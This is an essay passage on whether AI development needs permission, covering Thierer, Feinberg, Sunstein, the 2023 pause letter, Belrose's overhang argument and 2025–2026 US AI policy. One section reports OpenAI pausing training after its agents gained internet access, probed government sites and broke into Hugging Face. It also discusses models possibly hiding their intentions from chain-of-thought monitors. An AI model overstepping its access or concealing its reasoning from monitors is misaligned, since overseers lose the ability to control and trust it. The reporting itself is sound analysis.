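Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, developed this approach into a general theory in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society should otherwise deal with problems if they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as holding back a new technology until its developers can show that it is safe.

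Thierer's main reason is that nobody knows enough in advance. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely through trial and error, and that requiring a guarantee of safety before any trial prevents this learning. A regulator deciding in advance has to imagine the injuries that a court could examine after an accident. Prior approval also delays harmless products, and nobody campaigns for the ones that are never made as a result.

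An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a share h of new products would each do damage D before anyone could withdraw them, even though their makers know that victims can sue. A review before release costs c per product, including the cost of delay, and catches a share q of the harmful ones. The review is worth having if:

q × h × D > c

If 2 per cent of products are harmful, and review catches half of them and costs 1 per product, then review is worth its cost only if D, the damage from one harmful product, is above 100. A faulty shopping site probably does less damage than that, so Thierer's default is right for shopping sites. A model that helps someone shut down a power grid might do far more damage, even if only a very small share of models could help with that. Thierer could reply that c, the cost of review, is larger than it looks because review keeps some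 products from being made.

Remedies after harm also require a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the dangers of their products, and it has the practical advantage that courts act only after an accident. It works badly when the damage could exceed a company's assets, or when victims can't trace it to the company responsible. AI developers know their own models best, which supports Thierer's position. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt any of them, and a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

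Thierer also proposes keeping and extending the immunities of online intermediaries, such as those in Section 230. This is hard to reconcile with his reliance on lawsuits, because Section 230, whatever its merits for free speech, removes a legal remedy for harm without adding any check to prevent it.

Thierer makes an exception to the presumption for the gravest dangers, accepting restrictions in advance when a danger is probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. For superintelligence, a lot depends on whether a danger needs all of these features or only some. Human extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can demonstrate that it is probable or immediate, least of all by pointing to earlier cases. If all five features are required, the danger of extinction might not qualify for restrictions until it was too late to act.

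### The presumption of liberty and risks to other people

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out a philosophical basis for this kind of default in *Harm to Others* (1984), which examines when a state may use the criminal law against its citizens. He argued that a legislator who can either impose a duty on people or leave them free should, other things being equal, leave them free, because "coercion always needs some special justification". His clearest example of such a justification is preventing harm to other people.

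Feinberg thought that a risk of harm could also justify prohibiting conduct, and that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it had to be. The legislator combines gravity and probability into an overall risk and weighs that against the conduct's usefulness to the person who engages in it and to others. So the presumption of liberty still requires the state to give a reason for forbidding dangerous conduct, but a small chance of a terrible outcome can be reason enough.

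This makes Feinberg's presumption easier to rebut than Thierer's, at least if Thierer requires the danger to be probable. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected number of deaths as 100 certain deaths. Feinberg's legislator could treat the two as roughly equal grounds for prohibition, while a legislator who required probable harm would act only in the second case.

Feinberg's method requires an estimate of the probability of harm, though, and competent people disagree enormously about that probability for advanced AI. A legislator with no idea of the probability might fall back on the presumption in favor of liberty and leave developers free. But the case for liberty is strongest when people risk only themselves or others who have agreed to the risk. Someone who tries an experimental chatbot has arguably accepted its risks, but someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted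 attack has not, and that person also has a claim to liberty. A company's claim is also less direct than a person's, because a company has no life of its own to lead and any loss of liberty falls on its staff, owners and customers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended stronger property rights than Feinberg did, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid an activity that is too dangerous to them but should compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. His example is someone with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Applied to AI, this might mean that the public could halt a model but would owe something to people who lost out because of the halt. It's less clear that the public would owe the developer its lost profits, because Nozick's argument concerns disadvantages in living an ordinary life, such as being unable to get around.

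### Sunstein's objection

Thierer and the 1997 Framework both describe regulation as something the government adds to a free market. Cass Sunstein attacked this way of thinking in his Columbia Law Review article *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. Critics usually say that the judges interfered too much with elected legislators. Sunstein thought their deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as a natural baseline, so that a law seemed neutral only if it left that distribution alone. But the distribution depended on legal rules about property and contract, which judges and legislators had made and could change.

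For example, cedar trees in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. The state ordered owners to cut down their infected cedars without paying them for the value of the trees, and an owner sued. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the order. The law would determine whether the cedar owners or the orchard owners lost their trees, and the Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the fungus destroy the orchards would have been "none the less a choice".

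AI companies work within the same kind of legal structure, even where no statute mentions AI. Under negligence law, a victim must usually show that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, so victims bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some unusually dangerous activities, the developer would bear that cost. Both are legal rules, so a legislature that keeps negligence has chosen who should pay for these accidents.

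Contract law lets developers limit what they owe their customers, but a contract can't bind a stranger injured by the product. Copyright law determines whether a company may train a model on a novel without paying the novelist. Other laws stop rivals and thieves from copying the finished model. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its opening section presents the refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation as an achievement, then commits to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A company that benefits from both gets active help from the government as well as light regulation.

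Section 230 probably protects AI developers less than it protected Prodigy's successors. It covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot generates its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have both said it doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over what generative AI produces. If courts agree, the law that shaped the internet's permissive default would leave much of AI subject to ordinary liability.

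Sunstein's objection refutes the claim that leaving AI companies alone is neutral, but it doesn't show that they should need permission. Thierer can drop that claim and defend negligence law, contracts and release without permission by their results, as he mostly does already. The objection also applies to the other side, because a world without superintelligence is no more neutral as a starting point for the law than one with many AI start-ups.

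The United States chose the opposite default for medicines. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children. A 1938 law required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress required makers to wait for the FDA's approval and to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better, though others attribute part of the fall to other causes. A trial can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure in a defined group of patients, but it is much harder to say what an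 equivalent trial would be for an AI model that people can use for almost anything.

### Whether the default changed in 2026

By the spring of 2026, people in Washington were discussing an "FDA for AI", according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let the government test models before release since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that this testing was voluntary when it argued that no new legislation was necessary. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June shortened the voluntary government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

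The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners, and the public might wait longer than 30 days. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission to develop or release a model.

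So the 1997 default survived on paper. The order relied on punishing people after they misuse AI, and it told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting those who use it to break into computers. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the president couldn't have imposed licensing by order even if he had wanted to. Heath expected the courts to stop any such scheme immediately unless a law from Congress supported it.

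In practice, the government intervened in two companies' releases that same month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which once covered encryption, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

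Adam Conner recounts most of these events for the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together they amount to one, because a company that refuses a request now knows what the government did to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, arguing that OpenAI's case showed Anthropic's was not a one-off.

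The evidence is suggestive but limited to one forced withdrawal and one launch that the government delayed by about twelve days with the company's agreement. The clearest test would be whether a company could decline to share a covered model, release it anyway and suffer no consequences. If companies never dare to try, the legal right to release a model without permission has lost much of its practical value. But the pressure seems to fall only on the few developers whose models are good enough at hacking to worry the government. A start-up with an ordinary AI product can presumably still release it as freely as in 1997.

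Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the framework, because the administration finished it around the beginning of August and never published it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published on the legal website Lawfare in October, that it remains unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may also share them with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July.

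This secrecy makes the arrangement worse in one respect than drug licensing. A drug company bears a heavy burden of proof, but it knows what it has to prove. Under Executive Order 14409, an AI developer has no legal burden of proof, and if it has one in practice, the public doesn't know what evidence would be enough or who decides.

In September the administration returned to something close to the first principle of 1997. On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on each model, an internal team to verify the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though it states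 that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the term therefore covers AI that already exists, so people who want to keep the world as it is, without superintelligence in the older sense, will need another word for what they oppose.

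The accord calls for developers to produce evidence for auditors and for their own boards, but it doesn't require them to withhold a model if the evidence is poor. It also leaves the government's June powers unchanged. A court could still decide that those powers don't cover the release of a model. Whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count as speech is unclear, as Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. If they do, officials would have to meet a very demanding standard to stop a company from publishing them, much as they did with Bernstein's code. But a court can rule on this only if someone brings a case, and if OpenAI did, the government could delay its next model, a risk Bernstein didn't face.

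## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The US government's interventions in June 2026 concerned models that companies had already built. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked companies to stop earlier, before training the next generation. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, eight days before the letter. The institute is a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and by Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype.

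The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. If the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Members of Congress used the same word in 2025 for a proposed ban on state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the requested pause covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market.

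When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, also signed, as his research institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The published count later reached 31,810.

### Who would have to make the case in month seven

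According to one sentence of the letter, laboratories should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Taken literally, that rule has no end date and puts the burden of proof on developers. Its baseline is a world without the new systems. But the letter also calls its request a "pause", which implies that continued development is the normal course, since people normally pause things they expect to resume.

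The difference would have mattered in the seventh month if the experts still hadn't finished their safety rules. Under the sentence about confidence, training would stay paused until developers had justified it. If the letter was asking for a six-month interruption, developers could start again, and anyone who wanted more time would have to argue for it. "At least six months" fits both readings. The ambiguity probably helped to collect signatures, because people who wanted a short break and people who wanted an indefinite ban could both sign.

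The letter's examples don't resolve it. In a footnote, the institute lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as cases where society "hit pause". The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. But hardly anyone who opposes human cloning or eugenics sees the halt as temporary.

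The letter is also unclear about the standard of proof. It calls for safety rules that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard used in criminal trials. It cites as precedent principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This is a much lower standard, since a car poses some risk and still meets it. Nobody in 2023 could have shown beyond reasonable doubt that a model stronger than GPT-4 was safe, so the pause might never have ended under the stricter standard.

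The letter also accepts GPT-4. It invites readers to enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems that already exist, so its baseline is the world of late March 2023. Whately's presumption favours whatever is established, but the public had known GPT-4 for only eight days. Under the reversal test, a signatory who thought GPT-4 was acceptable and its successor was not would also have to explain why the right level of capability happened to be the one OpenAI had just reached.

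GPT-4 was also a difficult limit to apply. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's size or how much computing went into training it, so other companies couldn't easily tell when they were about to exceed it. The limit would also have held back the leader while companies that were behind could keep training until they caught up.

### Cowen's claim that stasis was not an option

The letter assumed that the world could stay roughly where it was for six months. The economist Tyler Cowen denied this in an essay dated 27 March 2023, "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", which doesn't mention the letter. The version reprinted by the Free Press, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), argues that most living Americans have known only a world with two unusual features: American dominance that kept them fairly safe, and an absence of truly radical technological change.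 Cowen thinks AI is about to bring such change, and that Ukraine and Taiwan are straining American dominance.

Cowen then argues that nobody can foresee where such a change leads. When printing began, people had no real idea of its effects, which included both the scientific revolution and religious wars. He therefore rejects detailed arguments about AI causing human extinction and calls for "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the old stability will end anyway, so there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He then asks whether people will get something in return for the upheaval, and he thinks AI offers a great deal, including help with other dangers and longer American leadership.

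Part of this is right. If some upheaval is coming whatever anyone does about AI, it is a mistake to attribute all of it to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stability will fall by 100 units over the coming decades, and that it would fall by 60 without any further AI development. AI is then responsible for a loss of 40. Comparing AI with a perfectly stable world makes it look much worse than it is.

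But the remaining 40 still counts, and Cowen gives no reason to ignore it. People who can't keep the world as it is can still choose between more change and less, or between faster and slower change, and they have reason to care which is safer.

Cowen also gives too little support for the word "anyway." American dominance might fade whatever happens in AI. But by his own account, the technological half of the old stability ends mainly because of AI, with biomedicine as a possible second cause. Saying that this half will end anyway assumes that AI development will continue, which a pause would prevent. Cowen assumes this because he thinks international cooperation isn't available and that waiting would lead to a "more Chinese" version of the technology. These political forecasts may well be correct, but someone who rejects them can reject his conclusion without believing in stasis.

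Noah Smith (2023), an economics writer, liked Cowen's essay but thought people had already been living through radical technological change for over a decade. If he is right, the stasis Cowen described ended before GPT-4. A return to stability is then even less realistic, but AI is also less of a break with recent experience than Cowen believes.

### Alexander on the safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized a different part of the essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it would do, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

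He tries three ways of repairing Cowen's argument:

- Cowen might mean that inventions almost never destroy humanity, so people should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replies that the comparison class is open to choice. No major invention since agriculture has killed everyone, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.
- Or extinction might be only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so have a probability of about 1 per cent. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing further harmless outcomes, which shows that counting them isn't a way to measure probability.
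- The last version treats a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors who dismissed human-to-human transmission of the new coronavirus because no study had yet shown it.

The last reply matters most for the choice of baseline, because it applies Whately's point that presuming something is different from thinking it probable.

Alexander is right that we can't infer safety from ignorance. He also fairly complains that Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number. In the earlier invented example, where continuing AI development was worth 100 − 600p, its value is +94 at a 1 per cent risk, +40 at 10 per cent and −98 at Alexander's own estimate of 33 per cent. Cowen's phrase could describe the first two risks and perhaps even the third.

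Alexander's alternative is that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But this works only if the statement and its denial are equally likely to begin with, and the denial of "AI will kill everyone" covers a huge variety of futures. He pointed out the same problem with counting outcomes, though here there are two outcomes instead of a hundred. His estimate of 33 per cent doesn't depend on this rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

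A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, another reply to the essay, made a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without being able to predict how nuclear power will change civilisation. People can therefore assess a specific technical danger even when they can't predict a technology's long-term effects.

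Alexander leaves out the passage about stasis when he quotes the essay, and he never answers it. Cowen could therefore accept everything Alexander says about probability and still ask what the alternative to going ahead would be. They also describe the existing rules differently. Cowen thinks America built a decentralised society that could "take the plunge", while Alexander jokes that it built one for "excellence at strangling innovation". American rules for software support Cowen's description, and those for medicines support Alexander's.

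### Whether progress would jump when a pause ended

In September 2023 the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. None of the participants argued for a plain six-month stop like the letter's. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued in detail against a pause, and much of the argument depends on what would happen if AI development continued on its present course.

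Belrose begins by placing the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. She asks them to make it clear that the benefits would significantly outweigh the drawbacks. One reader of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so a significant risk from AI would already undermine her presumption. The reader is right that the usual presumption may not apply to AI, but supporters of a pause would still have to show that it would reduce the risk.

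Belrose's best-known argument against that is the hardware overhang, a stock of improved chips that nobody may yet use for training stronger models. Computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues through a pause of T years, it grows by a factor of:

2^(T/2.5)

After ten years that is 16 times as much, and after twenty years 256 times. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once. Capability might then skip several levels that they would otherwise have reached one at a time, with a chance to find and correct faults at each.

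The objection is that the pause would remove the series of intermediate models, even though the models at the end might be no stronger, and possibly weaker, than those uninterrupted development would have produced by then. Their absence is a loss only if researchers would have learned from the intermediate models.

For the letter's six-month pause, the formula gives about 1.15, a small jump of 15 per cent. The real jump would be larger because companies would also save up money and ideas during the pause, but the hardware argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against a six-month one.

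Lifting a long pause gradually would help less than one might expect. Suppose the pause lasts ten years and the government then relaxes its limit over the next five. If hardware improves sixteenfold during the pause and fourfold more while the limit is relaxed, the computing developers use grows 64-fold in those five years. It doubles every ten months, compared with every thirty months without a pause. A government could relax the limit more slowly, but Belrose doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

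AI capabilities would also keep improving during the pause. Belrose points out that better hardware makes running existing models cheaper, so they can try many ideas and check their own work. She also expects companies to exploit loopholes, for example by training a model that is nominally smaller than GPT-4 but uses its parts more efficiently.

Supporters of a pause might reply that chip makers would invest less if they couldn't sell to AI companies, which would shrink the overhang. This is plausible for today's chips. But for most of the years in Belrose's estimate, people bought graphics chips mainly for video games, so chips would probably still improve a good deal without AI customers.

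Her argument about research is more doubtful. She writes that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on AI safety had no general system to study and produced little of use. She calls this period the last "pause", although nobody had stopped AI development. Researchers in a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had GPT-4 to study, and few of them claimed to understand it already.

The argument about other developers depends on some countries staying out. Belrose predicts that the researchers who care least about safety would move abroad or work remotely for foreign laboratories, and that governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. The letter called for all key actors to join, so she is objecting to the partial pause she expects governments to deliver, not to the letter's proposal. She would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because she fears that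 the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Comparing realistic policies is sensible, but both sides of the comparison should be realistic. Belrose compares a leaky, badly timed pause with a future in which capabilities rise gradually and researchers use each tested generation to help control the next. She calls this slow progress "the default". People who expect capabilities to jump suddenly even without a pause, or expect companies to skip tests to beat their rivals, would find the pause less frightening because they compare it with a different future.

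Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported a pause on large training runs and agreed with David Manheim that it should come through an agreement among many countries. Others defended a national pause as a stop-gap until such an agreement existed. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure that anything follows it. That is correct, and calling a halt a "pause" likewise doesn't ensure that development resumes.

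### OpenAI's pause in 2026

No laboratory paused for six months as the letter asked, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company two weeks before the letter's date. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a pause might have changed little at the company the letter most concerned. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini.

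OpenAI did eventually pause, for its own reasons. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the company's second pause in three months. The first lasted two weeks and followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running throughout the September pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

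OpenAI's condition for resuming sounded like the letter's. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". But it is far easier to be confident about having added a safeguard than about a system's effects on the world. OpenAI could meet its condition in eleven days, and it judged for itself whether it had done so, while the letter had wanted outside experts to judge.

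The letter based its case for a pause mainly on a forecast of what stronger models might do, whereas OpenAI paused to investigate an incident. OpenAI's new procedures also call for pauses in response to observed behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. An alarm therefore changes the default from continuing training to stopping it.

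This arrangement avoids much of the dispute about forecasts and causes little disruption when nothing goes wrong. It works if the first failures are visible and fairly harmless. There is reason to doubt that they will be because, as Fortune notes, the written reasoning that models produce, which OpenAI monitors, doesn't always reflect what drives their behaviour. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If a model did hide them successfully, no alarm would go off and the default would stay in place. For this reason, the letter's supporters wanted to stop before the first alarm.

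The incidents support Belrose's view that researchers need models much stronger than GPT-4 to learn from, since OpenAI discovered these problems by working with such models. They are harder to reconcile with her confidence that alignment was going well. By August 2026, Altman had admitted that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

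Hardware overhang hardly matters for an eleven-day pause, since at Belrose's rate computing per dollar improves by less than 1 per cent in that time. Competition matters more. Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI paused alone nine days later.

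Axios reported that by mid-August, a month before that stop, the leading companies had all settled on the word "pacing". The word implies continued movement even more plainly than "pause" does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) uses it to mean joint action by the laboratories, together with government measures that change their incentives. "Pacing" could describe a very strict policy or almost none.

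OpenAI had made a more specific proposal on 28 September, while its training was still stopped. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The phrase presupposes that a run is under way, but the rule would put the burden of producing that documentation on the developer. It is still unclear how heavy that burden would be, because OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

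## The 2025 proposal to stop states regulating AI

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. Unlike the moratorium proposed in the pause letter, it would have let AI companies go on training ever larger models. People who had opposed a pause in 2023 now asked for time to think, and those who had wanted one objected that the world would keep changing in the meantime.

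### From the House bill to the 99–1 vote

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress often writes its own rules when it preempts state ones, but Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have preempted state AI rules without replacing them. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That would probably include credit scores, which lenders have used for decades.

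States could still have enforced provisions that carried a criminal penalty, and laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. The bill also seemed to exempt general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it joined the conditions with "and". Read literally, it exempted a general law only if that law also existed to make AI easier to deploy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the ban, told a hearing that states would remain free to apply consumer protection laws that didn't target AI, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

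The ban was a small part of a tax and spending bill, which passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, which would have failed if she had voted no. MeriTalk reported that she later said she hadn't known about the clause, which she called "a pause for 10 years in federalism".

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills of this kind, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal money. His text of 5 June offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). By 23 June the text described the ban as a "temporary pause" rather than a "moratorium", Axios (2025) reported, although it would still have lasted ten years.

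Cruz's committee described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate", because a state could decline the new money and keep its laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. An opposing analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website concluded that the text would freeze the entire $42.45 billion federal broadband programme until states certified that they had stopped enforcing AI laws, even if they didn't want the new money. Split evenly among 50 states, the new $500 million would come to $10 million each, and the $42.45 billion to about $850 million each. The government had already committed $317 million to Utah.

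Whether this was an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick argued that a threat would make someone worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, while an offer would make them better off. Utah could reasonably expect its $317 million, so attaching a new condition to that money was a threat. Attaching the condition only to new money would have been an offer. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2012, when it ruled that Congress could withhold new Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the programme but couldn't take away the funds they already received.

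On 29 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version. It exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) pointed out that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from imitation, burdens almost nobody except AI companies, so the compromise would probably not have protected the law Blackburn most wanted to save.

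More than 130 organisations objected that states would now have to prove that their laws met this test, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. A company that sues to block a law normally has to prove its case, but courts often ask whoever relies on an exemption to show that it applies, so the organisations may have been right. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports the deal and presents the change as only adding examples of laws that were already exempt.

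Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the provision, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

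### Attempts to revive the ban

The proposed ban returned within months. At a Senate hearing in September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Cruz that the administration did "not believe in allowing this patchwork to go forward", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). In November, Republicans tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, this time with President Trump's support. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, and Congress left the ban out.

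Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI rules that counted as "onerous" would also lose access to part of the broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. The order didn't cancel any state law, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that no president has the authority to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute through the next year. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. None of this had produced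 a federal statute by the end of November 2026.

Some states scaled back their AI rules anyway. Colorado had passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may have contributed, but businesses had objected to the law well before the executive order, so it's hard to say how much effect the order had.

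xAI has challenged other state laws in court, mainly on different grounds. On 27 July 2026 it sued on free-speech grounds to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people. The ban was due to take effect on 1 August, so xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the ban until the case was decided. Courts often describe such orders as preserving the status quo, but with a new law each side can claim the status quo, because the company can point to the years without a ban and the state can point to a law its legislature has already passed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused the request on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

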